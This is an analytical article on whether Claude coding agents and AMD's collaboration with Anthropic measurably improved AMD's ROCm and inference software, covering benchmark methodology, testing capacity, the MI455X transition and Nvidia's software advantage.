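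| Model | Old software | New software |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | SGLang 0.5.8, from February 2026 | ATOM 0.1.2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | vLLM 0.16.0 | vLLM 0.22.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | SGLang 0.5.2, from September 2025 | SGLang 0.5.13, from June 2026 |

(For DeepSeek-R1, the footnote gives 0.5.13 as both the old and the new version of SGLang. The name of the old software package contains 0.5.2 and a date in September 2025, so this is presumably a typing error.)

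Every model got a newer serving engine as well as a newer ROCm. Many contributors to vLLM and SGLang don't work for AMD, and some of their changes speed up any chip. GLM-5 moved to a different engine, from the open-source SGLang to AMD's own ATOM. In August, Quilici and colleagues found that on the related GLM 5.3, AMD was far behind Nvidia with SGLang but ahead over part of the range with ATOM. They also reported that most AI laboratories don't want to use ATOM in production because it lacks features they need. Customers who stay with SGLang won't get this part of the gain.

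The old version of vLLM also had a fault that made Kimi K2.5 fall back on a slow kernel when an operator split the model over eight GPUs. AMD tested on a server with eight GPUs but didn't report how it split the model, so it's unclear whether the fault affected its baseline. If it did, fixing it could account for much of the average speedup. For example, if one model became 7.5 times as fast and the other two 1.2 times as fast, the average would be 3.3. AMD didn't publish separate results for the three models. It also left out the prompt lengths, the number of simultaneous requests and the number formats, all of which can change the result.

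The training claim is even harder to check. The three models were DeepSeek-V2-Lite, Qwen3-30B-A3B and one that AMD calls DeepSeek-V3-16B, apparently a cut-down version of a much larger model. AMD listed only one set of software for them, ROCm 7.2.1 with version 26.3 of Primus, its training software. It didn't list the version of Primus or any other training program used in the baseline, and elsewhere in the same footnote it gave the new ROCm version as 7.2.2, not 7.2.1.

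These are reasonable tests of whether a customer who updates everything gets more from the same chips. They can't show how much AI-written code contributed, because gains from different sources multiply into a single total. Suppose the newer engines doubled the speed, kernels written by people added 30% and kernels written by agents added 27%. The total is 2 × 1.3 × 1.27, or about 3.3. If the engines added 10%, kernels written by people added 20% and kernels written by agents made the models 2.5 times as fast, the total is also 3.3. To tell these cases apart, AMD would have to run the new software twice, once with the agents' kernels and once with the kernels they replaced.

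Such a test would still cover all agents together, including Codex and Cursor. And AMD's results date from 7 July, two weeks before AMD and Anthropic announced their collaboration, so the collaboration can't have caused them.

### The record on InferenceX

SemiAnalysis reruns its InferenceX benchmark as the software changes, which makes it a better record of progress than a company's occasional tests. A server that handles more requests at once answers each one more slowly, so InferenceX measures a curve of tokens per second for each user against tokens per second for each GPU. A new version of the software moves the whole curve, usually by different amounts at different points, and headline figures tend to come from the point where it moved most.

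| Model and engine | Period in 2026 | Headline gain per GPU | A more cautious comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5, vLLM | 1–26 March | 7.7× | 4.7× with 64 requests, on eight GPUs both times |
| Qwen3.5, SGLang | 20 February – 19 May | up to 19× | 3.9× at 20 tokens per second per user |
| MiniMax M3, vLLM | June – early September | up to 4.45× | 2.1× to 3.4× on four GPUs both times |

The Kimi gain came largely from one small change. According to SemiAnalysis' *AMD MI355X Kimi K2.5 Inference*, AMD's fast attention kernel worked only when each GPU handled 16 or 128 attention heads, the parallel units that make up the attention step. When operators split Kimi K2.5 over eight GPUs, each GPU got eight heads, so vLLM fell back on a slower generic kernel. The fix repeats the eight heads to make 16, which lets the fast kernel run. The repeated heads add unnecessary arithmetic, but the fast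 kernel is still much faster than the generic one. With four requests at a time, output rose from 6.6 to 78.9 tokens a second per user.

The "25 days" in the headline is the time between two benchmark runs. vLLM accepted the repair on 6 March, five days after the first run. By the second run, SemiAnalysis had also changed its own recipe, turning on AMD's AITER kernels and dividing the model's experts among GPUs differently. Its 7.7-fold figure compares eight GPUs before with four after, because four had become the more efficient choice. The post reports that speed per user rose up to 15-fold at equal throughput, while Shan and colleagues later put the increase at up to 18-fold. Because the baseline was so slow, small differences in method can change the multiple a lot.

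The 19-fold gain on Qwen3.5, a large model from Alibaba, shows this more clearly. In February, AMD's set-up could give each user at most about 41 tokens a second, and only by running four requests on eight GPUs. At 40 tokens a second per user, it produced 192 tokens a second per GPU, while the May version produced 3,660, or 19 times as many. At 20 tokens a second per user, output per GPU rose from 1,259 to 4,861, less than four times as many. The February version couldn't reach 50, so no ratio can be calculated at that speed. SemiAnalysis' *AMD MI355X Qwen3.5 397B-A17B Inference* acknowledges part of this, noting that the old set-up was already collapsing at the point of the headline comparison.

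SemiAnalysis credits most of the improvement to three changes in SGLang that let it use AMD's kernels, but their measured effects seem too small to explain that much. One raised throughput by 30% for a single request, another by 4.6% with 16 requests, and the third by 1.9% with 64. Even multiplied together, which is generous because the tests differ, they come to about 1.4 times. Much of the rest probably came from later versions of the software and from running each copy of the model on two or four GPUs instead of the eight used in February. SemiAnalysis says two AMD engineers, Todd Chen and Jacky Cheng, wrote the three changes. It doesn't mention coding agents, though either engineer may have used one.

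MiniMax M3, which came out in June, has the best-documented history of the three. AMD published snapshots from 18 June, 26 June and 8 July. Its chips led Nvidia's at first, but the two were close by the last snapshot. In the first two, AMD's leading results used 4-bit numbers and Nvidia's used 8-bit ones, so part of AMD's lead came from the format. AMD had also added speculative decoding, in which a small model guesses the next few tokens and the large one checks them together. AMD did all this before the collaboration.

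### Even the engineers can credit the wrong change

vLLM's *Following the Bottleneck* (2026), by teams from AMD and the company Embedded LLM, goes through the MiniMax work on vLLM change by change. Sharing one expert's calculation with the others gave 30.2% more output with a single request but only 5.6% more with 128. Choosing tile sizes to suit the matrices that each GPU actually receives gave between 8% and 46%, together with a better order for the experts' work. A change to the kernel that picks out relevant parts of the prompt made it up to 48.9% faster, while the whole model gained about 3.3%. The engineers never measured the effect of some changes separately, including one that reduced the cost of starting each kernel.

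The engineers also withdrew a claim that part of the speedup came from compressing the data GPUs exchange to 4-bit numbers. They had turned this method on, but later found that it applies only to messages of at least 16 megabytes, and the ones they had in mind were about 1.5 megabytes. The logs showed that the method was on, but not that it had ever run.

These people knew the code, had the logs and were asking about a single technique. Working out what Claude contributed to all of ROCm is much harder, because an agent might suggest an idea that an engineer then implements, or write a kernel that the serving engine never calls.

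The Kimi repair illustrates another difficulty in assigning credit. It switched on a fast kernel that AMD's engineers had already written but that sat unused. Removing either the repair or the kernel would lose nearly the whole gain, so a test that removes one change at a time would credit each with almost all of it. If an agent had written the repair, AMD could truthfully announce that an AI-written change had made a model 12 times as fast, but the announcement would leave out years of human work on the kernels.

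### What changed after July

In August, SemiAnalysis' *MiniMax M3 on AgentX* described AMD's performance on the model as "horrible", especially with long prompts. AMD had led on the same model in June, but SemiAnalysis had since changed the test. The June prompts were about 8,000 tokens long, whereas AgentX replays coding agents' sessions, and a tenth of its requests to MiniMax M3 had more than 317,000 tokens. SemiAnalysis blamed AMD's engineering managers for rewarding work only on short requests.

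Quilici and colleagues identified one gap in ROCm. A server with long sessions runs out of GPU memory for stored results, so it moves some to the computer's main memory and copies them back when needed. Until version 7.14, ROCm had no function for sending many such copies as a batch, so vLLM had to send them one by one. If each copy has a fixed delay of 10 microseconds, for example, 10,000 copies add a tenth of a second of delay. None of AMD's best results on this model used main memory this way, while all of Nvidia's above 20 simultaneous sessions did.

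In September, SemiAnalysis reported that AMD had improved its performance on MiniMax M3 11-fold in under 19 days. The entire gain came after the collaboration began, so Claude could have contributed, although the collaboration was at most ten weeks old. But there are simpler explanations. A well-known firm had just published a harsh criticism with a diagnosis, AMD had a new public test to aim at, and the long requests had received little attention before. Quilici and colleagues counted more than 70 changes to serving engines and related software that used AgentX as a guide, some for AMD's chips and some for Nvidia's. Shan and colleagues also describe several AMD engineers as working "997" (nine to nine, seven days a week). Claude may have helped these engineers work faster, but the size of the gain isn't evidence that it did.

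An 11-fold gain means the old software took 11 times as long as it needed to, so about 91% of its time was avoidable. If it had been using 5% of what the hardware could do, it would now be using 55%, and any further speedup on the same hardware would be at most about 1.8-fold. Early support for new models also makes later gains look bigger. A company that publishes a slow version on the first day may later report a gain of 300%, while one that waits two months and starts from tuned software may report only 20% for reaching the same speed.

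The size of the improvement also depends on the measure. In vLLM's first test of MiniMax M3 with separate machines for prefill and decode, the typical user waited 223 seconds for the first token. After retuning, with half as many requests at once, the wait was 1.3 seconds, a 169-fold improvement. Throughput per GPU rose only about threefold, and once an answer had started, its tokens arrived more slowly, at one every 55 milliseconds instead of one every 31. vLLM warns against reading the comparison as a controlled speedup.

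ROCm 10, released in August, and ROCm 10.2.0, released in November, don't show whether Claude made AMD's software improve faster either. Some of the work in these releases is maintenance that agents could do well, such as merging Nvidia's NCCL updates into RCCL and testing the result. But AMD's 3.3-fold figure is for ROCm 7.2.2, not ROCm 10. A fair test of the later releases would change only the ROCm version and keep the model, engine, number format and traffic the same.

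### What agents are known to have done

The strongest public evidence for agents comes from SemiAnalysis's staff. Shan and colleagues list several fixes they made to serving engines with agents, mostly to get new models running on the day of their release. One fix enabled speculative decoding for MiniMax M3 on AMD chips. vLLM describes the same change, under the same number, as a step towards its results with that technique. Another fix corrected how the model's stored results are read on AMD's older MI300X. This appears to be the fix that vLLM says raised the model's score on a school mathematics test from 1% to 96%.

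Shan and colleagues wrote that their team of "2.5 engineers" couldn't have worked this fast three to six months earlier. They credit the models' persistence and the ability to run many agents at once more than the models' intelligence. This is a credible account from people who do the work, and it describes a plausible way for agents to speed up AMD's software, but it's only their impression. They used both Claude Code and Codex, didn't report which one wrote each fix, and needed reviewers from the vLLM project to get the fixes accepted.

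vLLM's article thanks Bryan Shan of SemiAnalysis among many others and never mentions AI-written code. A reader of that article alone would conclude that people had written everything. Other accounts of AMD's progress may leave out agents in the same way, including the Qwen3.5 post that names two engineers. The lack of credits to Claude in such accounts is therefore weak evidence that it wasn't involved.

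Anush Elangovan has talked more openly about using Claude than anyone else at AMD. The Chain of Thought podcast episode *250,000 Lines of Code/Week* describes him running 10 to 12 Claude Code agents on three machines and using 6.5 billion tokens a week. In one night, his agents rewrote Slurm, a widely used program that schedules jobs on large computers, in Rust. He runs the agents with an option that lets them act without asking permission, and he sees testing as the new form of code review.

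This shows that at least one senior person at AMD uses Claude on a very large scale, but not that customers' models run faster as a result. A rewritten scheduler might help AMD's engineers share their test machines, but that depends on how well it works after the first night. Output of this size would also be hard to review by reading, so its value depends heavily on the tests.

Elangovan's other comments make it difficult to choose a "before" period. On a podcast by LinearB, a company that makes tools for software teams, he recalled that about six months earlier he had thought of agents as little more than prompts run on a schedule. His view had since changed completely. AMD's engineers therefore seem to have taken up agents gradually, with individual enthusiasts well ahead of the rest, and some had been using Claude since at least January. Comparing the six months before 22 July with the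 six months after would mean comparing two periods of Claude use, and Claude might have been very useful in both even if there was little difference between them.

### Evidence that would settle the question

AMD could start by labelling every change to ROCm with whether an agent wrote it, which model the agent used, how much an engineer altered it and how long the review took. It would then record whether anyone had to revert or fix the change within, say, three months. The labels would have to be compulsory, because the credits that Claude Code adds are optional.

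Comparing defect rates directly would be unfair if agents get the easier jobs. If 2% of agents' changes fail and 4% of engineers' changes do, the reason may be that the agents mostly updated documentation and build scripts. AMD should compare changes of the same kind, such as new attention kernels, and count wrong answers separately from crashes. In one early version of vLLM's MiniMax work, for example, the transfer of stored results between machines finished normally and throughput looked healthy, but the model got almost every mathematics question wrong. With labels in place, AMD could also build a version of ROCm without the agents' kernels and measure how much slower it runs, although changes can depend on one another.

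Outsiders can more easily track how long AMD takes to support a new model, and that time had already fallen sharply before the collaboration. According to SemiAnalysis' *AgentX industry impact*, AMD's first public recipe for disaggregated inference reached InferenceX in January 2026, months after Nvidia's, but its recipe for MiniMax M3 was there on the day the model came out in June. AMD can't get faster than release-day support, so a stricter measure is needed to track further improvement.

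A stricter measure would catch problems like those with Kimi K3, which came out around the time the collaboration began. Quilici and colleagues report that it worked on the MI355X with vLLM on the first day for short, single requests, but that AMD's kernels failed in long sessions of many turns and the combination was unusable for the first week. A useful measure might be the number of days until a model gives correct answers on both long and short requests and reaches 80% of the speed it has three months later. AMD could use old versions of the software to calculate this for models back to 2024.

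New models also differ in how much work they need. GLM 5.3 is GLM 5.2 with further training, so most of the old kernels should carry over, whereas MiniMax M3 introduced a new kind of attention. With perhaps ten important open models a year, a few easy ones could make AMD look much faster. Comparing AMD's times with Nvidia's for the same models would help correct for this and show whether AMD was catching up. But Nvidia's engineers use coding agents too, so the comparison could easily miss a benefit that both companies were getting.

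AMD could answer the question more directly by randomly assigning similar jobs to engineers with and without Claude. A third group using a competing agent would show what Claude adds over its competitors. To measure the effect of the collaboration itself, AMD would need another group that used Claude as any customer can, without Anthropic's engineers or special access to AMD's documents. AMD would count all the engineers' time, including reviews and later repairs. The people testing the results wouldn't know which group had done the work.

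If the time for a typical job varies by about a factor of two in either direction, the study would need roughly 50 jobs in each group to detect a 1.5-fold saving four times out of five. With four groups, that makes 200 jobs, a modest number for a company with thousands of software engineers.

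## What holds the work back?

However fast Claude writes code, someone still has to test it, review it and get it working with the rest of the system. Suppose, for illustration, that moving software to a new chip takes 12 months: nine to write the code and three for validation, the tests and trial runs that show whether it is correct, fast and stable. If an agent cuts the coding to three days, that part goes about 90 times as fast, but the whole job still takes just over three months, so it goes only about four times as fast. An even faster agent could save at most three more days. Halving the validation time as well would bring the job down to about seven weeks.

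The real split could be quite different, and agents can also help with testing. But they might make validation longer, because they produce more code and engineers know it less well than code they wrote by hand. If validation grew from three months to five, the job would be little more than twice as fast.

### Too few machines

AMD's engineers complained most in July 2026 about a lack of stable GPU clusters for development and automated tests, according to Shan and colleagues. They had enough GPUs for work on a single server, which holds eight. The shortage affected inference spread over several servers, where AMD was also furthest behind. AMD was adding 2,000 MI355X GPUs that month and expected another 6,000 MI325X and MI355X GPUs later in the year. The analysts thought that even then, AMD's developers would have less than a tenth of the stable capacity that Nvidia's have.

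Coding agents make the shortage worse. An engineer working on multi-server inference used to need a couple of servers, but can now run dozens of agents that each need their own. If 24 agents each tested on two servers at the same time, one engineer would occupy 384 GPUs. The 2,000 new GPUs would be enough for five engineers, and all 8,000 for about 20. Actual demand is lower, since agents spend much of their time reading and writing code and can take turns on the servers. If each agent needed servers a tenth of the time and sharing were perfect, the 8,000 GPUs would support about 200 engineers. An agent tuning one kernel usually needs only one GPU, so during the shortage AMD can use agents more easily on kernels than on the multi-server problems that now matter more.

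The clusters also kept changing. Shan and colleagues wrote that AMD relied too heavily on temporary clusters and moved its teams from one cloud company to another. After a move, engineers may have to set up the network and drivers again, and they can't reliably compare new speed measurements with old ones. An agent left to work over a weekend needs to keep the same machines until Monday.

These figures come from the analysts, not AMD, and engineers rarely say they have enough machines. But AMD also missed several testing goals that depended on the machines, which makes the complaint more believable. Simulators that predict how a large group of servers will behave could reduce the need for real ones, though engineers would still have to confirm the results on hardware.

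### Tests that can block a change

vLLM shows how much computing power the tests for a busy project need. In June 2026 its maintainers accepted 1,918 changes, about 64 a day. The project's automated tests used 13 million minutes of machine time that month, the equivalent of about 300 machines running day and night. That comes to roughly 113 machine-hours for each accepted change, including nightly tests and changes that failed. A verdict took one to two hours on average. For an agent that writes a fix in ten minutes, nearly all the time goes on waiting.

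AMD missed its goal of bringing its gating tests in vLLM to at least 90% parity with those for CUDA by its event on 23 July. Shan and colleagues reported that AMD's vLLM team was making good progress until AMD's leaders took some of the team's clusters for other work. Unstable machines then set the team back further in the week of the event.

AMD did better on a different measure, its test pass rate. In January it reported that 93% of vLLM's test groups were passing in its own CI, up from 37% in mid-November 2025. This was a large improvement, but AMD could have a high pass rate with few gating tests. For example, if CUDA had 100 gating tests and AMD ran 50 of them, passed 47, and could block changes with 20, AMD's pass rate would be 94% but its gating parity would be 20%. In January AMD was working with vLLM's maintainers to make more of its tests gating. In June it added gates for eight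 major groups of tests, including attention and three kinds of speculative decoding. A July patch cleaned up unreliable tests so that they could block changes again.

Gating tests become more important as agents produce more changes. If one change in 50 breaks something on AMD's chips, 64 changes a day would cause one or two faults. Three times as many would cause almost four, and engineers would have to find them among 192 changes. vLLM has a bot that runs all the tests each night, looks for the change responsible for any new failure, and proposes undoing it. The bot identifies the failure and its cause correctly about 70% of the time, and a maintainer has to review each proposal. A gating test catches the fault before anyone else builds on it. It also gives the agent that caused the fault a reason to fix it, since an agent told to get a change accepted can ignore a test that doesn't block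 acceptance.

Every contributor has to wait for gating tests, though. If a change must pass 50 tests and each fails by accident 1% of the time, about 40% of good changes will hit at least one false failure. vLLM's maintainers can hardly let AMD's tests block everyone's work if the machines that run them are unreliable, so AMD can't fix its testing just by having Claude write more tests.

AMD made more progress with SGLang, whose nightly tests included disaggregated inference on two MI355X servers from June. But AMD had also planned to match Nvidia's nightly tests for network cards in llm-d, a project for running inference on Kubernetes, which many operators use to manage their servers. In July, Shan and colleagues put AMD's parity there at 0%.

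Even a full set of gating tests would miss some faults. In May, vLLM issued two emergency patches within days of releasing version 0.20.0, which had broken one model and slowed another on Nvidia's chips. The project had no automatic check that ran those models from start to finish on that hardware. It has since added nightly speed and accuracy tests for 17 combinations of model and chip, including some on the MI300X and MI355X.

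### A new chip with a different instruction set

AMD has to redo much of its fastest code for the MI455X. Chips and Cheese's *AMD's Instinct MI455X* (2026) describes the chip as ending a line of designs that AMD had used in its computing GPUs for nearly 15 years. Nvidia's engineers have an easier transition because the instruction set of their new Rubin chips is very similar to the previous generation's.

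The MI455X's smaller thread groups are enough to break a kernel written for the MI355X. On the MI355X, a group of 64 threads might each hold one number that the kernel needs to add up. Each of the first 32 threads adds the number held by the thread 32 places further along to its own. The kernel then repeats this with 16 threads, then eight, until one thread has the total. On the MI455X, a group has only 32 threads, so the partners needed for the first step are in another group. If all 64 numbers are 1, a port that doesn't account for this could return 32 instead of 64.

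Other changes affect speed. Chips and Cheese reports that each compute unit has twice as much fast memory as before and that one load can deliver the same data to several units. A group of threads can use up to four times as many registers, which hold the numbers the group is working on. The chip also has the copying circuits that AMD's older GPUs lacked. But each half of the chip now has a separate 96-megabyte cache that the other half can't read. A simple port of a kernel designed for the MI355X may give correct answers but leave much of the new hardware unused.

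AMD also has to keep improving the MI355X because customers will use it for years, so engineers have to test many changes on both chips. vLLM has seven implementations of attention for AMD, which the project presented as proof that the work had moved beyond porting. They help customers get more speed but also give AMD's engineers more code to adapt and maintain.

Shan and colleagues examined the public code for the MI455X in July:

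| Software | State in July 2026 |
|---|---|
| PyTorch | Basic support in AMD's version, but only for a future ROCm release; several fast kernels unavailable and no tests on the chip |
| AITER and FlyDSL | Well over 100 proposed changes since spring, about a quarter of them closed without acceptance |
| vLLM | Four models running on a simulator and early chips, with unstable results |
| SGLang | A nightly build, but no tests of whether it worked |
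| ATOM | Code for moving stored results between machines, tested on the MI355X |

The public software was therefore not ready for most customers when AMD called PyTorch, vLLM and SGLang "already enabled" that week. OpenAI's early use of Helios suggests that some private software was well ahead of the public versions. AMD had hoped to run nightly tests of vLLM and SGLang on the MI455X by the July event. Shan and colleagues heard that the tests had slipped to October, though AMD was trying to have them ready in August or September.

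In November AMD's release notes still didn't list the chip as supported for either engine, but AMD did have a result from that month's MLPerf, an industry benchmark. *AMD MI455X Beats Nvidia on LLM Tokens per Dollar* (Hart, 2026) reported that the MI455X produced 21,333 tokens a second per GPU on DeepSeek-R1, which AMD said was up to 30% more than Nvidia's published result for Vera Rubin. AMD had based its July speed comparison of the two companies' racks on modelling, so a measured result is much better evidence that the chip and its software work.

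The result is far from proof that Anthropic could serve Claude on Helios. It comes from MLPerf's offline test, in which all the requests are available at the start and no user is waiting for an answer. DeepSeek-R1 also dates from January 2025, so AMD had plenty of time to prepare for it. Quilici and colleagues planned to add Helios to InferenceX, a harder public test, by the end of 2026.

The supply of new chips also limits software work. According to Tom's Hardware's *AMD denies report of MI455X delays*, SemiAnalysis had predicted that AMD would ship only samples and small volumes of Helios in the second half of 2026, and that mass production and the first tokens for customers would be delayed until the second quarter of 2027. Anush Elangovan replied, "On target for 2H 2026." The two positions are partly compatible, because AMD could deliver its first racks on time and still take months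 to build many more. While the chips are scarce, AMD's engineers and its customers compete for them. Claude can write a kernel for a chip it can't access, and a simulator may show whether the kernel's output is correct, but tuning for speed usually requires the chip itself.

### Parts that fail together

Large models need several optimisations at once. DeepSeek-R1, for example, has 256 experts in each of the layers that use them. On eight GPUs, each GPU holds 32 of a layer's experts. With wide expert parallelism, an operator might spread them over 64 GPUs, so that each holds only four and has more memory left for users' requests. But the GPUs then have to send each token's data to the GPUs that hold its experts and collect the results. The operator may also want to use 4-bit numbers, speculative decoding and separate machines for prefill and decode. Each feature affects where data is stored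 or what format it has, so code written for one can break another.

SemiAnalysis has repeatedly criticised AMD for such failures. By July the situation had improved, and AMD had run DeepSeek-V4 and a Kimi model with their experts spread across four servers. But Shan and colleagues found that success still depended on the model and how the machines were arranged. AMD's engineers had excluded one Kimi set-up after a memory fault. Another worked only if they turned off graph capture, which saves time by launching a recorded series of kernels together.

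None of the public software could yet use wide expert parallelism on the MI455X. MoRI, AMD's library for sending data between GPUs, had gained some support for the new chip, but SGLang's build contained an older version, and vLLM's build for the chip left MoRI out. This is a serious gap for Helios, since the main reason to join 72 GPUs in a rack is to let them work closely on one model.

In August, Quilici and colleagues tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on MI355X servers with requests from coding agents. Separating prefill from decode raised throughput only slightly under heavy load and made performance worse when the system had to answer quickly. Users also waited much longer for the first token. One cause was a setting meant to raise throughput, which held back new prompts for up to 30 steps so that the GPUs could process fuller batches. Someone who tested only throughput wouldn't notice the harm.

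Testing every combination takes a lot of GPU time. For example, ten models, two types of GPU and five optional features that can each be on or off make 640 combinations. If each test takes an hour on two eight-GPU servers, the full set needs 10,240 GPU-hours, which would occupy all 2,000 of AMD's new GPUs for about five hours. AMD could perhaps run the full set every night if its engineers didn't also need the GPUs, but it couldn't do so for every change.

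Nvidia's software has the same kind of problem. When Kimi K3 came out, it was too big for one server of Nvidia's B200 chips, so vLLM divided its layers between servers. Speculative decoding didn't work with this arrangement, and the MI355X was well ahead until vLLM's developers fixed it. SGLang had a fault that a speed test alone would not have revealed. It occurred when SGLang combined reuse of earlier prompts with separate prefill and decode machines. If the two groups of machines divided the stored results differently, some results ended up in the wrong place. In a test with a shared prompt of 127,500 tokens, the model found only 2 of 128 hidden pieces of information before the repair and all 128 afterward.

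Claude could help find such faults, but it would need several servers to reproduce them and tests that check the answers as well as the speed. An agent that sees only one kernel can't discover that its change breaks another part of the system. Similarly, AMD's earlier kernel faults appeared only at certain levels of traffic.

### Reviewers and unwritten knowledge

Experienced engineers still have to approve important changes. If vLLM's maintainers averaged half an hour on each of the 64 changes they accept daily, reviewing would take 32 hours a day, which is full-time work for four people. Three times as many changes would require 12 people. Agents can do a first review, but someone has to decide whether a faster kernel justifies more complicated code, or whether a change for AMD might cause problems for other users.

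Some delays have little to do with writing code. AMD had been maintaining its own copy of NIXL, Nvidia's library for moving stored results between machines. At an Nvidia event in 2026, SemiAnalysis asked whether Nvidia would accept AMD's changes into NIXL. The maintainers said yes, and SemiAnalysis encouraged AMD to try. An AMD engineer submitted the first change on 15 May, and NIXL accepted it on 4 June after several rounds of review. Claude might have written the code in an afternoon, but that wouldn't have helped until someone knew Nvidia would accept it. In July, NIXL still had no automatic tests on AMD GPUs, so a later change could break AMD support without anyone noticing.

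AMD also depends on a few specialists. Shan and colleagues found that the same five or six engineers write most of MoRI and are responsible for its plans for the second half of 2026, which include a new communication system, support for Helios, and storage of results across GPU memory, main memory and disks. Agents could write much of this code, but if other teams use Claude to send these engineers many more changes, reviews could take up most of the engineers' time.

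Much of what these specialists know may not be written down, and Papermaster has acknowledged that agents don't yet suit poorly documented work. If a network card drops its connection under heavy load, or a test fails whenever another team is using the same cluster, Claude could spend days trying to fix the problem by changing code that is already correct. Even experienced engineers have had little time to learn such things about the MI455X.

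## Does this weaken Nvidia's software advantage?

Commentators call the cost and risk of moving AI software off Nvidia's chips the "CUDA moat". Soon after Tom Brown described Claude's weekend on AMD's rack, the analyst Austin Lyons declared that the era of the moat was over, 李 reported. The argument for this claim is that buyers stay with Nvidia largely because moving their software is expensive, and that coding agents now do much of that work cheaply, which helps AMD more than Nvidia. On this view, buyers will choose chips mainly on price, performance and supply.

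AMD agrees that Nvidia's software advantage is weakening. Andrew Dieckmann, who runs its data-centre GPU business, said in July that he hardly discusses CUDA with customers any more. Most of them work through serving engines and never touch it, and in 2026 agents began helping them tune their software for AMD. 快科技's *NVIDIA最深的护城河要凉！AMD放言：CUDA已不值一提* (2026) reports his remarks and notes his commercial interest. In *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026), a paper on training models with AMD chips, Zhang, Rahman and other engineers at Meta and AMD wrote that agents had "fundamentally lowered the cost of switching".

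Shan and colleagues think agents weaken Nvidia's software moat and help AMD offset its larger number of engineers, provided AMD gives the agents enough machines. They also think "the moat has moved" to running models across many servers, where AMD is weaker.

### What keeps buyers with Nvidia

Companies have built millions of lines of code and many internal processes around CUDA, according to 凤凰网科技's *英伟达护城河告急* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Business Insider article. Amazon's internal documents described CUDA as a main obstacle to adoption of its own AI chips. This is fairly good evidence for the first premise, since Amazon had no reason to exaggerate CUDA's strength in private.

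But buyers have reasons besides switching costs to avoid AMD. Microsoft bought the MI300X but skipped AMD's next two chips because of unreliable memory and poor software. Cheaper switching wouldn't have changed that decision. In Sequoia Capital's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, Patel, the firm's founder, argues that Nvidia's moat was never really about CUDA, because developers also shape their models to fit particular chips. DeepSeek chose the size of its experts to suit Nvidia's Hopper, and the resulting model runs poorly on Google's chips. An agent can write new kernels for such a model, but it can't change the size of the experts without retraining the model.

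The cost of moving also matters less for larger orders. Suppose a move costs $50 million in engineers' time and AMD's chips are 10% cheaper for the same work. A buyer spending $100 million would save $10 million, less than the move would cost, while a buyer spending $10 billion would save $1 billion, 20 times the cost of the move. If agents cut that cost to $5 million, the smallest order that justifies moving falls from $500 million to $50 million. Cheaper porting should therefore sway mid-sized buyers more than the largest ones. The largest buyers gain mostly from faster porting, because chips worth billions lose value while the software is being prepared.

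### Who gains more from agents

AMD's clearest advantage is that agents can read and change its compiler and most of its kernels. Nvidia keeps some of its best code closed, including cuDNN, its library of neural-network operations. Agents have still written fast code for Nvidia's chips. *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026) describes an agent that wrote attention kernels for the Hopper and Blackwell generations without using cuDNN or Nvidia's other kernel libraries. The agent's kernels were on average 10% faster on Hopper and 7% faster on Blackwell than the best existing kernel for each case. On Blackwell, though, the agent's kernel was faster in only 63 of 124 cases, and cuDNN had the fastest existing kernel in 92.

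An open library is still easier to repair, but an agent that can write a good kernel from scratch has less need to see someone else's code.

AMD's smaller workforce doesn't by itself mean that agents help it more than Nvidia. If Nvidia has ten engineers for each of AMD's and agents triple everyone's output, Nvidia still gets ten times as much done. AMD gains more only if it has easier improvements left to make. Suppose AMD's kernels reach 40% of what the hardware allows and Nvidia's reach 80%. If agents raise both to 90%, AMD's kernels become 2.25 times as fast and Nvidia's 1.125 times as fast. This is the strongest argument that agents weaken Nvidia's software advantage, and the large gains on neglected AMD kernels are consistent with it. The argument holds until the next chip or model arrives, when both companies have to start tuning again.

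Ankit Patel, Nvidia's vice-president for developers, told Business Insider that Nvidia also uses coding agents to develop CUDA faster and test it more widely. Tom's Hardware reported that more than 30,000 Nvidia engineers use a specialised version of Cursor and produce three times as much code as before, although TechRadar objected that the amount of code is a poor measure of productivity. OpenAI says 40,000 Nvidia employees have access to Codex and claims a tenfold speedup in their research workflows. Nvidia wrote that debugging that used to take days now takes hours. Like AMD's tenfold goal, these claims come from companies with something to sell and lack a published baseline, but they do show that Nvidia has adopted agents on a very large scale.

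Nvidia also uses Claude, so AMD's collaboration with Anthropic doesn't give it sole use of Claude for kernel work. *AVO*, an Nvidia paper from March 2026, describes an internal coding agent, powered by Claude Opus 4.6, that repeatedly rewrote attention kernels for the B200, a Blackwell chip. Nvidia compared the results with cuDNN and with FlashAttention-4, the latest open-source kernel. AMD's researchers used the same Claude model in their kernel tests.

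Other researchers are improving Nvidia's software for free. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) reports fast kernels for Nvidia's B200 chip, covering mixture-of-experts models and sparse attention, which uses only part of the earlier text. The team wrote none of the code by hand and used about 1.9 billion tokens. Cursor ran several agents together on 235 kernel problems, using 27 B200s. AMD benefits from similar outside work, but more researchers have Nvidia chips.

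### What the models have read

Language models are trained on far more CUDA than AMD code, which should make agents better at programming Nvidia's chips, but there are few direct measurements of this effect. *Kevin* (2025), a study of training a model to write CUDA kernels, reports that CUDA makes up less than 0.01% of the Stack, a large collection of public code, so Nvidia's lead comes from a small share of the training data.

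*Opal* (2025) tested a tool that gives a language model performance data and asks it for improvements, first on CUDA programs and then on HIP versions of them. For the more complex HIP programs, the model suggested syntax that the researchers called CUDA-specific, which they attributed to a lack of HIP in its training data. Their examples are unconvincing because HIP accepts both expressions they quote. The model was also older than the ones engineers used in 2026.

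The difficulty is more likely to be that habits learned from Nvidia code produce AMD code that compiles correctly but runs slowly. In Triton, a programmer can set the number of stages, which controls how many steps ahead a kernel loads its data. Zhang and colleagues found that Nvidia's recent chips often do best with four to seven stages, while AMD's MI350X, the air-cooled version of the MI355X, does best with about two. An agent that has mostly read Nvidia code may start with the wrong number, but it can find the right one in a few runs or read it in a guide such as AMD Skills. The gap in training data therefore probably slows an agent down on most kernels without preventing it from writing good ones. In Alibaba's tests, a library of AMD examples helped Claude beat production code.

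The MI455X may reduce this handicap, since its thread groups are the same size as Nvidia's and Shan and colleagues describe its copying circuits as almost identical to Nvidia's. More of what an agent knows about Nvidia's chips should therefore apply to it.

### Beyond single kernels

Even if agents gave AMD equally fast kernels, Nvidia could keep its lead in systems of many machines. The newest large models have up to 512 experts in a layer but use only about four to ten for each token, which makes it more important to spread the experts over many GPUs. Nvidia reports up to 2.28 times more output per GPU from doing this with one DeepSeek model. An inference engine can hide the delay while GPUs exchange data for one batch of requests by computing another batch at the same time.

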